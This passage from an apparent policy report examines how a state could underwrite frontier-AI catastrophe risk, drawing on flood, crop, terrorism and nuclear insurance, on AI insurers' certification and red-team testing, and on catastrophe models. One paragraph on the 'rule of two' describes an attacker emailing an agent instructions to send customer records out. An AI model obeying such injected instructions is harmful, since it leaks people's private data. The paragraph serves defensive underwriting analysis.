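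FEMA can compare flood insurance with other property insurance. An AI programme would have no similar business as a benchmark, so the state would need the right to audit its agents' actual costs from the start.

### Who decides what caused the damage?

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, flood insurers had to decide how much of the damage to each house came from wind and how much from water. Ordinary homeowners' insurance covers wind but excludes floods. Many families had bought their homeowners' and flood policies from the same company, which paid wind claims with its own money and flood claims with FEMA's.

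Suppose a house had $200,000 of damage, half from wind and half from water. An honest adjuster would charge $100,000 to each policy. If the company blamed everything on water, the family would still receive $200,000, but taxpayers would pay the company's $100,000 share. The family would have little reason to object unless the damage exceeded the flood policy's limit, which is $250,000 for a house.

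Two claims adjusters, Cori and Kerri Rigsby, accused State Farm of passing off wind damage as flood damage in Mississippi so that the federal flood programme would pay for it. In 2013 a federal jury found that the company had submitted a false flood claim for one house, and the Supreme Court left the verdict in place in 2016. The verdict doesn't show how common the practice was, and FEMA couldn't tell from its own records because it did not systematically collect the companies' wind claims.

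After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, companies faced the opposite complaint, that they paid too little from the flood programme. An engineer who inspected a house in Long Beach, New York, concluded that the storm had damaged its structure. A colleague who had not visited the house rewrote the report to blame long-term ground movement. A federal magistrate judge exposed the change in November 2014.

FEMA then let Sandy victims ask for a new review of their claims. By January 2018, about 85 percent of those who asked had received more money, $258.6 million in all, according to the Congressional Research Service. FEMA paid about another $164 million to settle lawsuits. People who believed they had been underpaid were the most likely to ask for a review, so the error rate for all Sandy claims was probably much lower than 85 percent.

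A cautious company has a reason to underpay flood claims, even though the money belongs to the government and the company gains nothing directly by keeping payments low. Under the current contract, FEMA can refuse to reimburse a payment that the company has not documented properly. A company that pays too much may therefore have to cover the mistake itself, while one that pays too little usually risks only an appeal.

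An AI programme could have both problems. Suppose an insurer sells cyber policies to hospitals and also handles claims for the state's AI backstop. After a large attack, it would save money by concluding that a frontier model had caused the damage, because the backstop would then pay. FEMA requires its companies to keep federal money in separate accounts and to cooperate when it reinspects claims. An AI backstop should also have someone with no policies at stake decide the cause.

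### Crop insurers choose which risks to keep

Federal crop insurance pays farmers when bad weather or falling prices reduce their income from a crop. The Department of Agriculture sets the premium rates, and an insurer that operates in a state must sell to every eligible farmer there. The government pays part of the farmers' premiums and part of the insurers' expenses.

Crop insurers, unlike flood insurers, keep some of the risk. Under the Standard Reinsurance Agreement, an insurer can pass most of the risk on a policy to the government or keep a larger share. It will usually want to keep the policies that the government has priced too high and pass on those priced too low.

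In the example below, an insurer sells two groups of policies at the government's rates, each group for $10 million. It expects fewer claims from group A, so it keeps 80 percent of that group and only 20 percent of group B. The percentages are invented, and the real agreement reduces the insurer's share as gains or losses become extreme.

| | Premiums | Claims | Insurer's share | Insurer's result | Government's result |
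|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $10 million | $7 million | 80% | $2.4 million gain | $0.6 million gain |
| Group B | $10 million | $13 million | 20% | $0.6 million loss | $2.4 million loss |
| Total | $20 million | $20 million | | $1.8 million gain | $1.8 million loss |

If the insurer had guessed wrong and the claims had been reversed, it would have lost $1.8 million. Good judgment is therefore worth up to $3.6 million to this insurer, although it has no say over the price. A flood company would not share in the gain or the loss.

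However, the insurer's gain in the table comes entirely at the government's expense. The flood programme may soon have a similar problem. The review council wants private insurers to take over some federal flood policies voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service warns that insurers may pick the profitable, lower-risk policies and leave FEMA with the houses most likely to flood.

The state could use this selection to its advantage in an AI backstop. Suppose it charges five developers the same premium, and an insurer must keep at least 1 percent of the risk on each but may keep up to 5 percent. If the insurer keeps 5 percent on four developers and 1 percent on the fifth, the state learns that the insurer considers the fifth the riskiest for the price, and could raise that developer's premium the following year. The insurer might exploit this by keeping only 1 percent on a safe developer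 for a year so that its premium goes up, then taking the full 5 percent. Competition among several insurers would make that harder, if the state could find several willing to take part.

### Terrorism insurers set their own prices

Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars but did little to change this practice, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which cites research by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky. Trout is also lead author on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and works for the same AI insurer.

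This history counts against the expectation that insurers will study a risk because they bear it. Before the September 11 attacks, insurers bore all of the insured terrorism losses but had hardly priced them. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

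Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, but they set the price and customers can decline it. The Treasury reinsures all the insurers on the same terms without examining the buildings they cover. It can pay only if an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses, and the programme covers losses up to $100 billion.

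Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines that the Act covers. It then pays 20 percent of any losses above that amount, and the Treasury pays 80 percent. An insurer with $2 billion of such premiums and $2.4 billion of terrorism losses would pay the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $800 million. The Treasury would pay $1.6 billion, some of which the industry would have to repay.

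Insurers now put more effort into assessing terrorism risk than they did before 2001. Trout reports that a market for terrorism models has developed and that insurers charge some sectors more than others, though underwriters doubt the models' accuracy. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the programme's 20 percent shares and how much to the shock of the attacks. Free federal cover weakens insurers' incentive to manage the risk. An insurer that concentrates its customers in one business district keeps all their premiums but would pay only a fifth of its losses above the deductible. No attack has triggered the programme, so neither the insurers' prices nor the Treasury's claims process has been tested in practice.

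Britain charges for its backstop through Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer it set up in 1993 after bombings by the Provisional IRA led insurers to withdraw. Insurers that join pay premiums that vary with the postcode of each property they cover. According to Collier and colleagues, the members together pay roughly the first £260 million of losses from an attack. Pool Re's savings and private reinsurance cover losses up to £9.5 billion, and the Treasury would lend it the money for any losses above that.

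Pool Re has paid the Treasury £1.4 billion for this guarantee. Collier and colleagues prefer its design to the American one because the price varies with risk. But the price depends on postcode, which is a rough measure of risk, closer to the NRC's population formula than to an inspection of each building. An AI backstop that reinsured on similar terms would still need someone to assess how risk differs among five developers.

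### Do insurers judge a risk better when they bear it?

Nuclear insurance offers some evidence that private insurers can judge risk better than the state. Trout cites a 1981 study that used insurers' premiums to infer how often they expected serious damage to a reactor core. The study arrived at about once in 400 years of operation for each reactor, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer.

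The comparison makes the insurers look somewhat better than they should, because the government-commissioned report came out in 1975, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the study of premiums came after it. Premiums also include the cost of capital and an extra amount for uncertainty, so a cautious insurer's premium can look like a high estimate of the risk. Even so, nuclear insurers had reason to distrust an optimistic official estimate, because they would lose money if it was wrong.

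Trout argues that insurers would have a similar reason to study frontier AI if the law made them cover a few developers for a large amount. An insurer with thousands of small customers can adjust its prices as claims come in, but a single claim could ruin an insurer that covers five developers for catastrophe, so it should invest in modelling and preventing disasters. Trout also says that insurers have priced the dangers they recognized fairly well but failed badly when they overlooked one, as they did with large-scale terrorism. Even with billions at stake, an AI insurer could therefore overlook the kind of failure that would ruin it.

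### How large a share would matter?

An insurer that covers only the first $500 million of a loss, as ANI does for nuclear plants, has no stake in the state's layer. With the same $500 million, it could instead cover half a percent of a $100 billion state layer. It would then have only a small stake in how large a disaster became, because each extra $1 billion of damage would cost it $5 million.

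To see how much research such a share would justify, suppose that a team of AI specialists costs $20 million a year, and that the safety measures it makes developers adopt reduce the chance of a $100 billion loss by a fifth. The next table shows the average yearly saving for the whole layer and for insurers with different shares.

| Annual probability without the team | Saving for the whole layer | Insurer with 1% | Insurer with 5% | Insurer with 20% |
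|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $200,000 | $1 million | $4 million |
| 1 in 100 | $200 million | $2 million | $10 million | $40 million |

Hiring the team pays off only for an insurer with a 20 percent share, and only if the chance of a disaster is as high as 1 in 100 a year. At that probability, the team would save the whole layer ten times its cost, but an insurer with a 5 percent share would still lose money by hiring it. The state would therefore have to pay for the assessments directly, as it pays companies to handle flood insurance paperwork. The insurer's share would then mainly discourage careless work.

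Average losses understate how strong an incentive an insurer has to avoid losses if it fears bankruptcy. Losing five percent of the layer, or $5 billion, could destroy a company, so its managers might spend heavily to prevent it. But if the company has only $1 billion of capital, its owners cannot lose more than that, and someone else must pay the other $4 billion. The state would therefore have to check the insurer's finances as carefully as the developers'.

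### Would reinsurers accept the role?

Hurricane Katrina cost private insurers $67 billion in 2025 dollars, according to Collier and colleagues, so the industry could afford a $5 billion share of an AI backstop. Reinsurers also take risk from governments when they can model it and like the price. For 2025, they agreed to cover $757.8 million of the flood programme's losses for a premium of $139.9 million (Gallin, 2025, *FEMA saw 50% rise in number of participating reinsurers*). The number of participating reinsurers rose by half from the previous year.

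FEMA paid about 18 cents for each dollar of that cover. At the same rate, a $5 billion share of an AI backstop would cost about $920 million a year. The rate for AI could be lower, because a large AI loss is much less likely than a flood loss, but reinsurers would still charge for tying up capital. If their investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year on $5 billion, that charge would be $250 million a year. If the chance of losing the full $5 billion were 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss would be only $5 million a year. A state can borrow more cheaply than reinsurers can raise capital, so it would be paying mostly for their judgment and discipline.

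Reinsurers might refuse to cover the risk at any price the state would pay. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that advocates federal reinsurance for cyber risk, points out that most companies use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. A reinsurer therefore cannot do much to reduce its risk of many claims at once by covering more insurers. It could spread the risk even less across five AI developers.

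Trout expects insurers not to offer deep catastrophe cover to AI developers unless the law requires developers to buy it. If the developers did not organize their own insurer, the government could force insurance companies into a joint pool. That would secure the money, but companies forced to join might do as little assessment as the rules allowed. Trout also concedes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry, so the pool would begin with few people able to assess a model.

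Pool Re's purchases of private reinsurance suggest that a voluntary arrangement is possible once a state has agreed to take the most extreme losses. Reinsurers of an AI backstop would probably want a fixed limit on their losses. They would also want other policies to exclude any loss that the backstop covers, as in nuclear insurance, so that they would not also pay for it through the cyber policies they already reinsure.

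## What can specialist AI insurers already underwrite?

A few insurers and start-ups already inspect AI systems, decide which ones to cover and price the risk, so they are obvious candidates to underwrite frontier developers for a state. But most of their customers use AI or build products on another company's model, and their policies are far smaller than a state backstop would be.

### The market in late 2026

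The table lists five of the sellers and the reported maximum payout on each one's policies. Most of the details come from CSIS.

| Seller | What it covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents, such as wrong information given to a customer | $50 million |
| Armilla | Underperforming AI, false or inaccurate output, and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
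| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large businesses over their use of generative AI | $9.25 million |
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system's failure to reach an agreed level of performance | No more than $50 million |
| CFC | AI losses, now written explicitly into seven existing types of policy | No more than $50 million |

The limit for Testudo comes from an online guide, Agent Insured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), and is less certain than the others. The $50 million figure for Munich Re and CFC is the top of the range that CSIS gives for all specialist AI cover. Standalone policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

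The start-ups mostly rely on other companies to bear the losses. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that chooses customers and issues policies on behalf of insurers, and is backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate in the Lloyd's of London market. AIUC works with a partner insurer and earns a commission that partly depends on results, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. It could hardly bear the risk alone, since it launched with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025), less than a third of its largest policy limit. Testudo entered the market with Gallagher Re, a broker that finds insurers to take on risk. Munich Re, by contrast, is a large reinsurer that can pay claims from its own capital. CFC's AI cover is part of a wider policy, so the insurer behind that policy pays.

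When an insurance agent misjudges a risk, it loses commission, while the insurer behind it loses capital. A state that hired an agent such as AIUC or Armilla for its technical skill would therefore get less of the financial discipline that should set insurers apart from auditors.

The sellers also assess AI systems in different ways. Under aiSure, which dates from 2018, Munich Re and the customer agree on a performance target, such as 95 percent accuracy, and the policy pays if the system falls below it. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and then insured it this way. Armilla AI provides an independent certification of the AI system with each policy and draws on more than 500 earlier evaluations. Testudo compiles data on US lawsuits over generative AI. The cumulative number of these lawsuits grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. CFC added its AI cover to types of policy that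 insurers have traditionally sold based on a questionnaire. Beazley, another insurer, now asks applicants a structured set of questions about how they govern AI.

Munich Re's method is the easiest to check, because a tool that screens thousands of mortgages soon produces enough results to measure its accuracy. An insurer could not check a frontier developer against a target rate of catastrophes in the same way, because catastrophes would be too rare.

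### One application to AIUC

AIUC has the most detailed public method. It bases its cover on AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it launched in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for jobs such as customer support, was the first company insured under a policy based on AIUC-1.

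An applicant first chooses which agent to certify. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, says that companies typically start with their riskiest agents, such as those that make the most decisions alone or handle the most sensitive data. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant has a good deal of freedom in this choice.

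AIUC's staff then collect the company's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and help it fix any gaps. An underwriter might check that an agent follows the "rule of two", which means it does at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages or make important changes. An agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends replies does all three, so an attacker could email it instructions to send the records out.

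Next, AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test prompts. ElevenLabs's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company did not publish how many they failed. Even if they passed every test, their failure rate under test conditions could still be as high as about 1 in 1,950, at the 95 percent confidence level, or roughly 500 failures in a million calls. Each category had only about 417 tests on average, so the limit for a single category would be closer to 1 in 140. Ordinary callers are less hostile than testers, so the real rate should be lower, but the tests alone can't show by how much.

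An accredited auditor then reviews the evidence. The auditor must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. Schellman says the whole process takes most organizations four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must pass new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC runs these tests, so they are third-party in the sense that the applicant doesn't run them. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter.

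*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the fullest case for this kind of technical underwriting. AIUC led the report, employs four of its 37 authors and sells the cover it recommends. The report compares AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and finds that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in tests. For false statements by an agent, AIUC-1 prescribes specific filters and citations, while the international standard ISO 42001 does not mention the problem. The report also lists as drawbacks that AIUC-1 is narrower, more burdensome and keeps changing.

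### From test scores to a price

The pricing formula from Trout and colleagues works best for a system like a customer-service agent. Suppose a lender's agent handles 2 million conversations a year, and tests under ordinary conditions find seriously wrong advice in 1 of every 10,000, or 200 bad answers a year. If 1 in 100 of those leads to a claim, and human errors of the same kind cost $20,000 each, the expected cost is $40,000 a year.

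The insurer might then add 50 percent because mistakes in finance are expensive, and 10 percent for accumulation risk, which brings the total to $66,000. With a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is about $73,300. If the lender installs a filter that halves the number of bad answers, the premium falls to about $36,700.

Trout and colleagues also want insurers to give discounts for safeguards. They note that cyber insurers take up to 25 percent off for excellent security, and that nuclear premiums can differ by about 40 percent depending on engineers' reports. But an insurer could easily count the same safeguard twice. If the tests ran with the filter on, the lower error rate already reflects it, and a further 25 percent discount would make the lender's premium about $9,200 too low.

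The method is much weaker for catastrophes. AIUC-1 requires companies to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. The standard also has no controls for the company that supplies the underlying model, so a frontier developer could not show that it was fit for a backstop just by applying for AIUC-1.

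Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. But under the arrangement Mindgard describes, most of the money at risk belongs to the partner insurer, which weakens their reply.

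### Insuring a user and insuring a developer

A business that uses an AI agent to answer its phones faces claims mainly over what the agent tells callers or does with their data. Thousands of businesses use agents in much the same way, so an insurer can compare them, spread its risk and keep each policy small. Trout and colleagues limit most of their report to such businesses and to companies that build products on frontier models. They expect private markets to provide virtually no cover for disasters above $50 billion.

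Contracts also put much of the everyday risk on the user. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. If a retailer pays $100,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $5 million, it can recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI and must ask its own insurer for the rest. The limit doesn't apply to third parties who have no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face had none when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and most people in a city that lost power after an AI-assisted attack would have none either. A backstop would mainly pay for harm to third parties like these.

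Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start in the underlying model, to limit accumulation risk. This is sensible for an insurer with limited capital, but it leaves out exactly the kind of loss that a backstop would cover, so the insurers' claims records will contain little about such losses.

A company that develops AI is easier to insure, in one respect, than a company that only uses it. AXA XL, a large insurer, introduced AI cover in October 2024 for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for companies that use services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can check the training data and testing of a company that controls its model, while a user can't inspect a model that another company controls. A frontier developer could show an underwriter almost everything, but it would still be difficult to insure because the underwriter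 must know what to look for and the possible loss is so large.

### Which skills carry over?

Specialist insurers could do several of a backstop underwriter's tasks. They know how to turn a vague promise about safeguards into a condition an auditor can check, and how to repeat tests during a policy. Quarterly testing clearly improves on the annual reviews common in insurance, though a developer might release an important model the week after a test.

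Specialist AI insurers are also learning how to investigate claims. To apply an exclusion for model failures, an insurer must find out whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the bare model, then checking the data the customer used to adapt it, the documents it retrieved and the instructions it received. If the bare model makes the same mistake, the developer is the more likely cause. A state would need investigators who can do this after a disaster, when the developer, its customers and their insurers would all have reasons to blame each other.

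Other skills would not carry over so easily. Testing whether a voice agent leaks a customer's address is little help in judging whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A certificate for a finished product also doesn't cover what happens inside a developer before release. Two of AIUC's founders have acknowledged part of this gap. Trout, Dattani and Kvist wrote in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that "sophisticated risk modeling for frontier AI systems" was still missing, and that AIUC was among the organizations working on it.

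Premiums in today's market would not pay for that work. An insurer charging $500,000 for each of its largest policies would have to sell 40 to fund a $20 million team of AI specialists, with nothing left for claims. Five frontier developers would pay it $2.5 million in total at that price. A $50 million policy limit would cover only 0.05 percent of a $100 billion layer. Specialist insurers could supply staff and methods to a state, but the state would have to pay for the research.

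### What cyber insurance suggests

A state that did pay would want to know whether insurers learn to judge a fast-changing technology well. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and concluded in 2025 that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. According to CSIS's summary of their study, cyber insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks.

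Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, disagrees with their conclusion but adds an example that supports it. After some breaches, insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This made the customer harder to sue but also kept them from learning how to prevent the next breach.

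Trout's main reply is that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, get security data from cloud companies, and agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. CSIS writes that cyber underwriters never acquired tools that could see inside their customers' security. Both descriptions are partly right. A scan can find an unprotected server, but it can't show whether staff would report a mistake or whether managers would delay a product to fix it. How staff and managers would act matters more at a frontier developer, whose most dangerous systems may not be connected to the public internet.

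Loss figures for large US cyber insurers don't settle whether careful underwriting works. Trout and colleagues compare these insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims and legal defence. Over eight years, the quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios averaged 29 percent below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues take this as evidence that careful underwriting works. But they sorted the insurers by their results, so a gap would appear even if all were equally skilled and some were lucky. An insurer can also lower its ratio by raising prices. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers did best year after year and their customers suffered fewer attacks than similar companies insured elsewhere.

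A survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues cite comes closer to this. Cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. Insurers may have caused some of that difference by demanding better security, but they may also have accepted safer companies.

Insurers tightened their terms only after paying many ransomware claims. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could have blunted the ransomware surge if the industry had agreed on minimum requirements, which would have spread controls such as the second login check much earlier. An insurer underwriting for a backstop can't wait to learn from repeated claims, because it hopes to avoid even one catastrophe.

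### A growing market is not proof of good judgment

This year's evidence gives some support to Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey's argument that a dedicated AI insurance market will develop. Agent Insured counted at least twelve insurers or programmes selling substantial AI liability cover by April 2026, and CFC added its AI wording in June. But over the same period, insurers were removing AI from ordinary policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April.

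The two trends are compatible. Insurers also excluded cyber risk from general policies before a separate market grew, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the AI cover they lose. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and even now insurance pays only 28 percent of an insured company's losses in the average breach. Abraham and Sharkey could be right that AI insurance will become a normal product even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that it won't make AI much safer. A state choosing an underwriter needs evidence on whether insurance makes AI safer, which sales figures cannot provide.

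### When insurance could make developers safer

In his December 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurers reduce harm in some industries and not in others. Insurance creates moral hazard, but it can still reduce harm overall if the insured company was already too careless and the insurer does enough to curb that carelessness. Trout thinks frontier developers meet the first condition because they are racing for customers, rivals benefit from their safety research, their founders tend to be overconfident, and they could not pay for the worst disasters.

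An example illustrates the last of these. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets could cause a $100 billion disaster, and a $20 million safety measure would lower the yearly chance by 1 in 1,000. The measure would save the public an average of $100 million a year. It would save the developer only $10 million, because the developer can lose only its own assets, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it. An insurer covering $50 billion of the loss would save $50 million and should insist on the measure. An insurer with a $50 million policy would save only $50,000, far less than the measure costs.

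Competition can also weaken insurers' demands, because a developer asked to take costly safety measures can move to a less strict insurer. Trout therefore favours legally requiring developers to carry deep cover for catastrophes from a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, over a broad requirement with shallow cover. A single insurer would have more power to enforce its conditions, but developers could not switch insurers to escape its mistakes, and the state would have no second opinion.

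Nuclear power is Trout's best example. He writes that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. But federal inspectors and the industry's safety body were working on the same plants, so the decline alone does not show how much the insurers contributed.

The current AI insurance market has few of the features Trout recommends. Several sellers compete, their limits are small and they mostly cover everyday failures. He also argues that even crude premiums can restrain an industry if they rise with its activity, but a premium of a few hundred thousand dollars a year would not slow a company with Anthropic's revenue. By Trout's reasoning, AIUC could sell many more policies like ElevenLabs's without making a catastrophe at a frontier developer any less likely.

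## Could catastrophe modelling firms supply the loss estimates?

Specialist AI insurers will not build a record of very large losses, because their policies exclude most such losses. Insurers of houses on a hurricane coast have a similar problem, because storms that could ruin an insurer rarely appear in their claims. They buy estimates from firms that build catastrophe models, the kind of simulation that the FAA uses for rocket launches. Moody's, Verisk and CyberCube sell such models or access to them. A state could pay firms like these to estimate what an AI backstop would lose.

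### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model has four parts. The event part lists possible disasters and estimates how often each one happens. The exposure part lists the property that insurers cover, where it is and what it is worth. The damage part estimates how much of that value each disaster would destroy. The financial part applies deductibles, limits and layers to work out who pays.

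In the invented example below, a model simulates 10,000 years of hurricanes on a coast with $2 billion of insured houses in a city and $500 million of insured houses on a rural shore. Private insurers pay the first $100 million of the loss from any storm, and the state pays the rest.

| Simulated storm | Times in 10,000 years | Value exposed | Share destroyed | Total loss | State's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
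| Severe, hits the city | 20 | $2 billion | 40% | $800 million | $700 million |
| Strong, hits the city | 80 | $2 billion | 15% | $300 million | $200 million |
| Strong, hits the rural shore | 200 | $500 million | 16% | $80 million | nothing |
| Weak, hits the city | 400 | $2 billion | 2% | $40 million | nothing |
| Weak, hits the rural shore | 800 | $500 million | 2% | $10 million | nothing |

To find the average annual loss, the modeller multiplies each loss by the number of times it occurs, adds up the results and divides by 10,000. The answer is $8 million a year, of which the state pays $3 million. The 1-in-100-year loss is the amount that a storm reaches or exceeds once a century on average. It is $300 million here, because 100 storms in the table cost at least that much.

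Two storms can also strike in the same year, so modellers publish separate figures for the largest single event and for the whole year. In a sample table from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2026), the 1-in-250-year loss is $500 million for a single event and $520 million for all events in a year. The average annual loss in the same table is $9 million.

The state's estimated loss depends entirely on the two largest storms. If the severe city storm were twice as common, the average total loss would rise by 20 percent, but the state's average loss would rise by 47 percent, to $4.4 million. The 1-in-100-year loss would not change. If the modellers had never thought of that storm, they would have estimated the state's average loss at $1.6 million, because any event missing from a model's catalogue has zero probability in the model.

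### How Florida checks private hurricane models

Modelling firms were selling hurricane models by the late 1980s, but most insurers still set prices from their own past claims. Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992. Within hours, Applied Insurance Research, now part of Verisk, estimated that insurers could owe more than $13 billion, which many of them found hard to believe. They paid about $15.5 billion, and several companies failed. Insurers then began to rely on the models when asking regulators for higher prices, and regulators had to decide whether to trust software whose workings were secret.

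Florida's legislature responded in 1995 by creating the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. One of its purposes, according to the *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), is to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". By law, an insurer seeking state approval for its home insurance prices must calculate hurricane losses using methods or models the commission has accepted, without adjusting them.

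The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes how the commission reviews hurricane loss models. The commission revises its standards every two years. They fall into six groups, including meteorology, statistics, building damage and computing. A modelling firm submits documents to show that its model meets the standards, and the commission lists anything missing. A professional team of outside experts then inspects the model at the firm's offices. The team's review of one model in May 2025 took three days. Finally, the firm presents the model to the commission and discusses its trade secrets in a closed session, and members vote in public, by roll call, on each group of standards. A firm whose model fails can appeal.

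The standards require a model to reproduce the losses from known hurricanes. The firm must also show how uncertain the results are and how much they change when it varies the inputs. In 2007 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, withdrew its new hurricane model for changes after the commission's professional team told it the model would not meet the standards (PropertyCasualty360, 2007). A company whose model failed that year complained that the commission was not adapting to newer methods.

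The closed sessions are a compromise. The Florida Senate explains that if the state published all of a model's internal details, anyone could copy the model and it would lose its entire value to the firm that built it. But some elected officials objected that insurers could manipulate secret models in their own favour, so in 2001 the legislature commissioned a public model from scientists led by Shahid Hamid at Florida International University (PropertyCasualty360, 2006). The commission reviews that model against the same standards as the private ones. It has accepted six models under its 2023 standards, five of them private.

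An AI commission could use much of this procedure. It could see a modelling firm's assumptions without publishing them, and it could refuse to let the state set premiums from a model that failed. That would partly address the kind of complaint the launch industry has made about secrecy at the FAA. But an AI commission couldn't test whether a firm's model reproduced the losses from past AI catastrophes. It could check the arithmetic and whether the firm had disclosed which guesses mattered most, and a model could pass both checks and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

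The review would also have to be faster than Florida's, which uses standards that are revised every two years, although it allows some updates in between.

### Three cyber models, one portfolio

Cyber models are a better guide than hurricane models to what the firms could do for AI, because neither cyber nor AI insurers have had a true catastrophe to learn from. A cyber model's exposure data include each insured company's revenue, industry, country and security measures. The main events it simulates are ransomware or other malicious software that spreads through a shared weakness, failures at cloud providers, and mass theft of data.

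The firms build their event catalogues in different ways. CyberCube starts from detailed scenarios of particular attacks and failures, of which it had 23 in 2019, according to Guy Carpenter's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019). Moody's prefers to model cyber events probabilistically, arguing that a fixed-scenario approach would need billions of scenarios because every piece of software creates some risk. Verisk offers a platform that lets an insurer run several independent cyber models side by side.

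The first public comparison of cyber catastrophe models took place at a London conference in 2019 and used a small set of American accounts. RMS (2019), which took part, concluded that modellers had no consensus on how likely or how costly extreme cyber catastrophes were. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) made a much larger comparison. The broker built a portfolio representing the global cyber insurance market in 2024, with $16.6 billion in premiums, and ran it through three models with their settings matched as closely as possible.

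| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest estimate is 2.3 times the lowest at the 1-in-200 level. At the 1-in-50 level it is 3.7 times the lowest, and more than five times the lowest for Asia and the Pacific alone.

The disagreement looks worse to a state that has to price a fixed layer. Suppose it covers the $1 billion of losses between $24 billion and $25 billion. In CyberCube's model, losses reach that layer about once in 50 years, so the cover costs an average of about $20 million a year. In Cyence's model, they reach it about once in 200 years, for an average of about $5 million a year, and in Moody's model even less often. Three experienced firms using the same data would therefore give the state prices that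 differ at least fourfold.

Guy Carpenter attributes the differences mainly to each model's estimate of how many companies one event would hit, and partly to its estimate of how often events occur. Both estimates depend heavily on expert judgment. The models' results are fairly close for data theft, which has happened many times, and furthest apart for cloud failures, which have few precedents. Guy Carpenter's earlier study, *Under the Lens* (2023), found that results also differed most for companies with revenue below $5 million, for which data are scarce, and were closer for large companies. An AI catastrophe has even fewer precedents than a cloud failure, so estimates of its losses would probably differ more.

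The estimates also change considerably from one edition to the next. In the broker's 2023 study, the 1-in-200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, compared with $20.1 billion to $45.6 billion in the later edition. Some of the increase came from growth in cyber insurance, but some came from new versions of the models, even though no catastrophe had happened in between. AI developers would want an explanation if a model update raised their premiums by a third.

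### What the outages showed

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. Within weeks, several firms had estimated what insurers would pay. The figures below come from Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024), except Cyence's, which comes from Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024).

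| Firm | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
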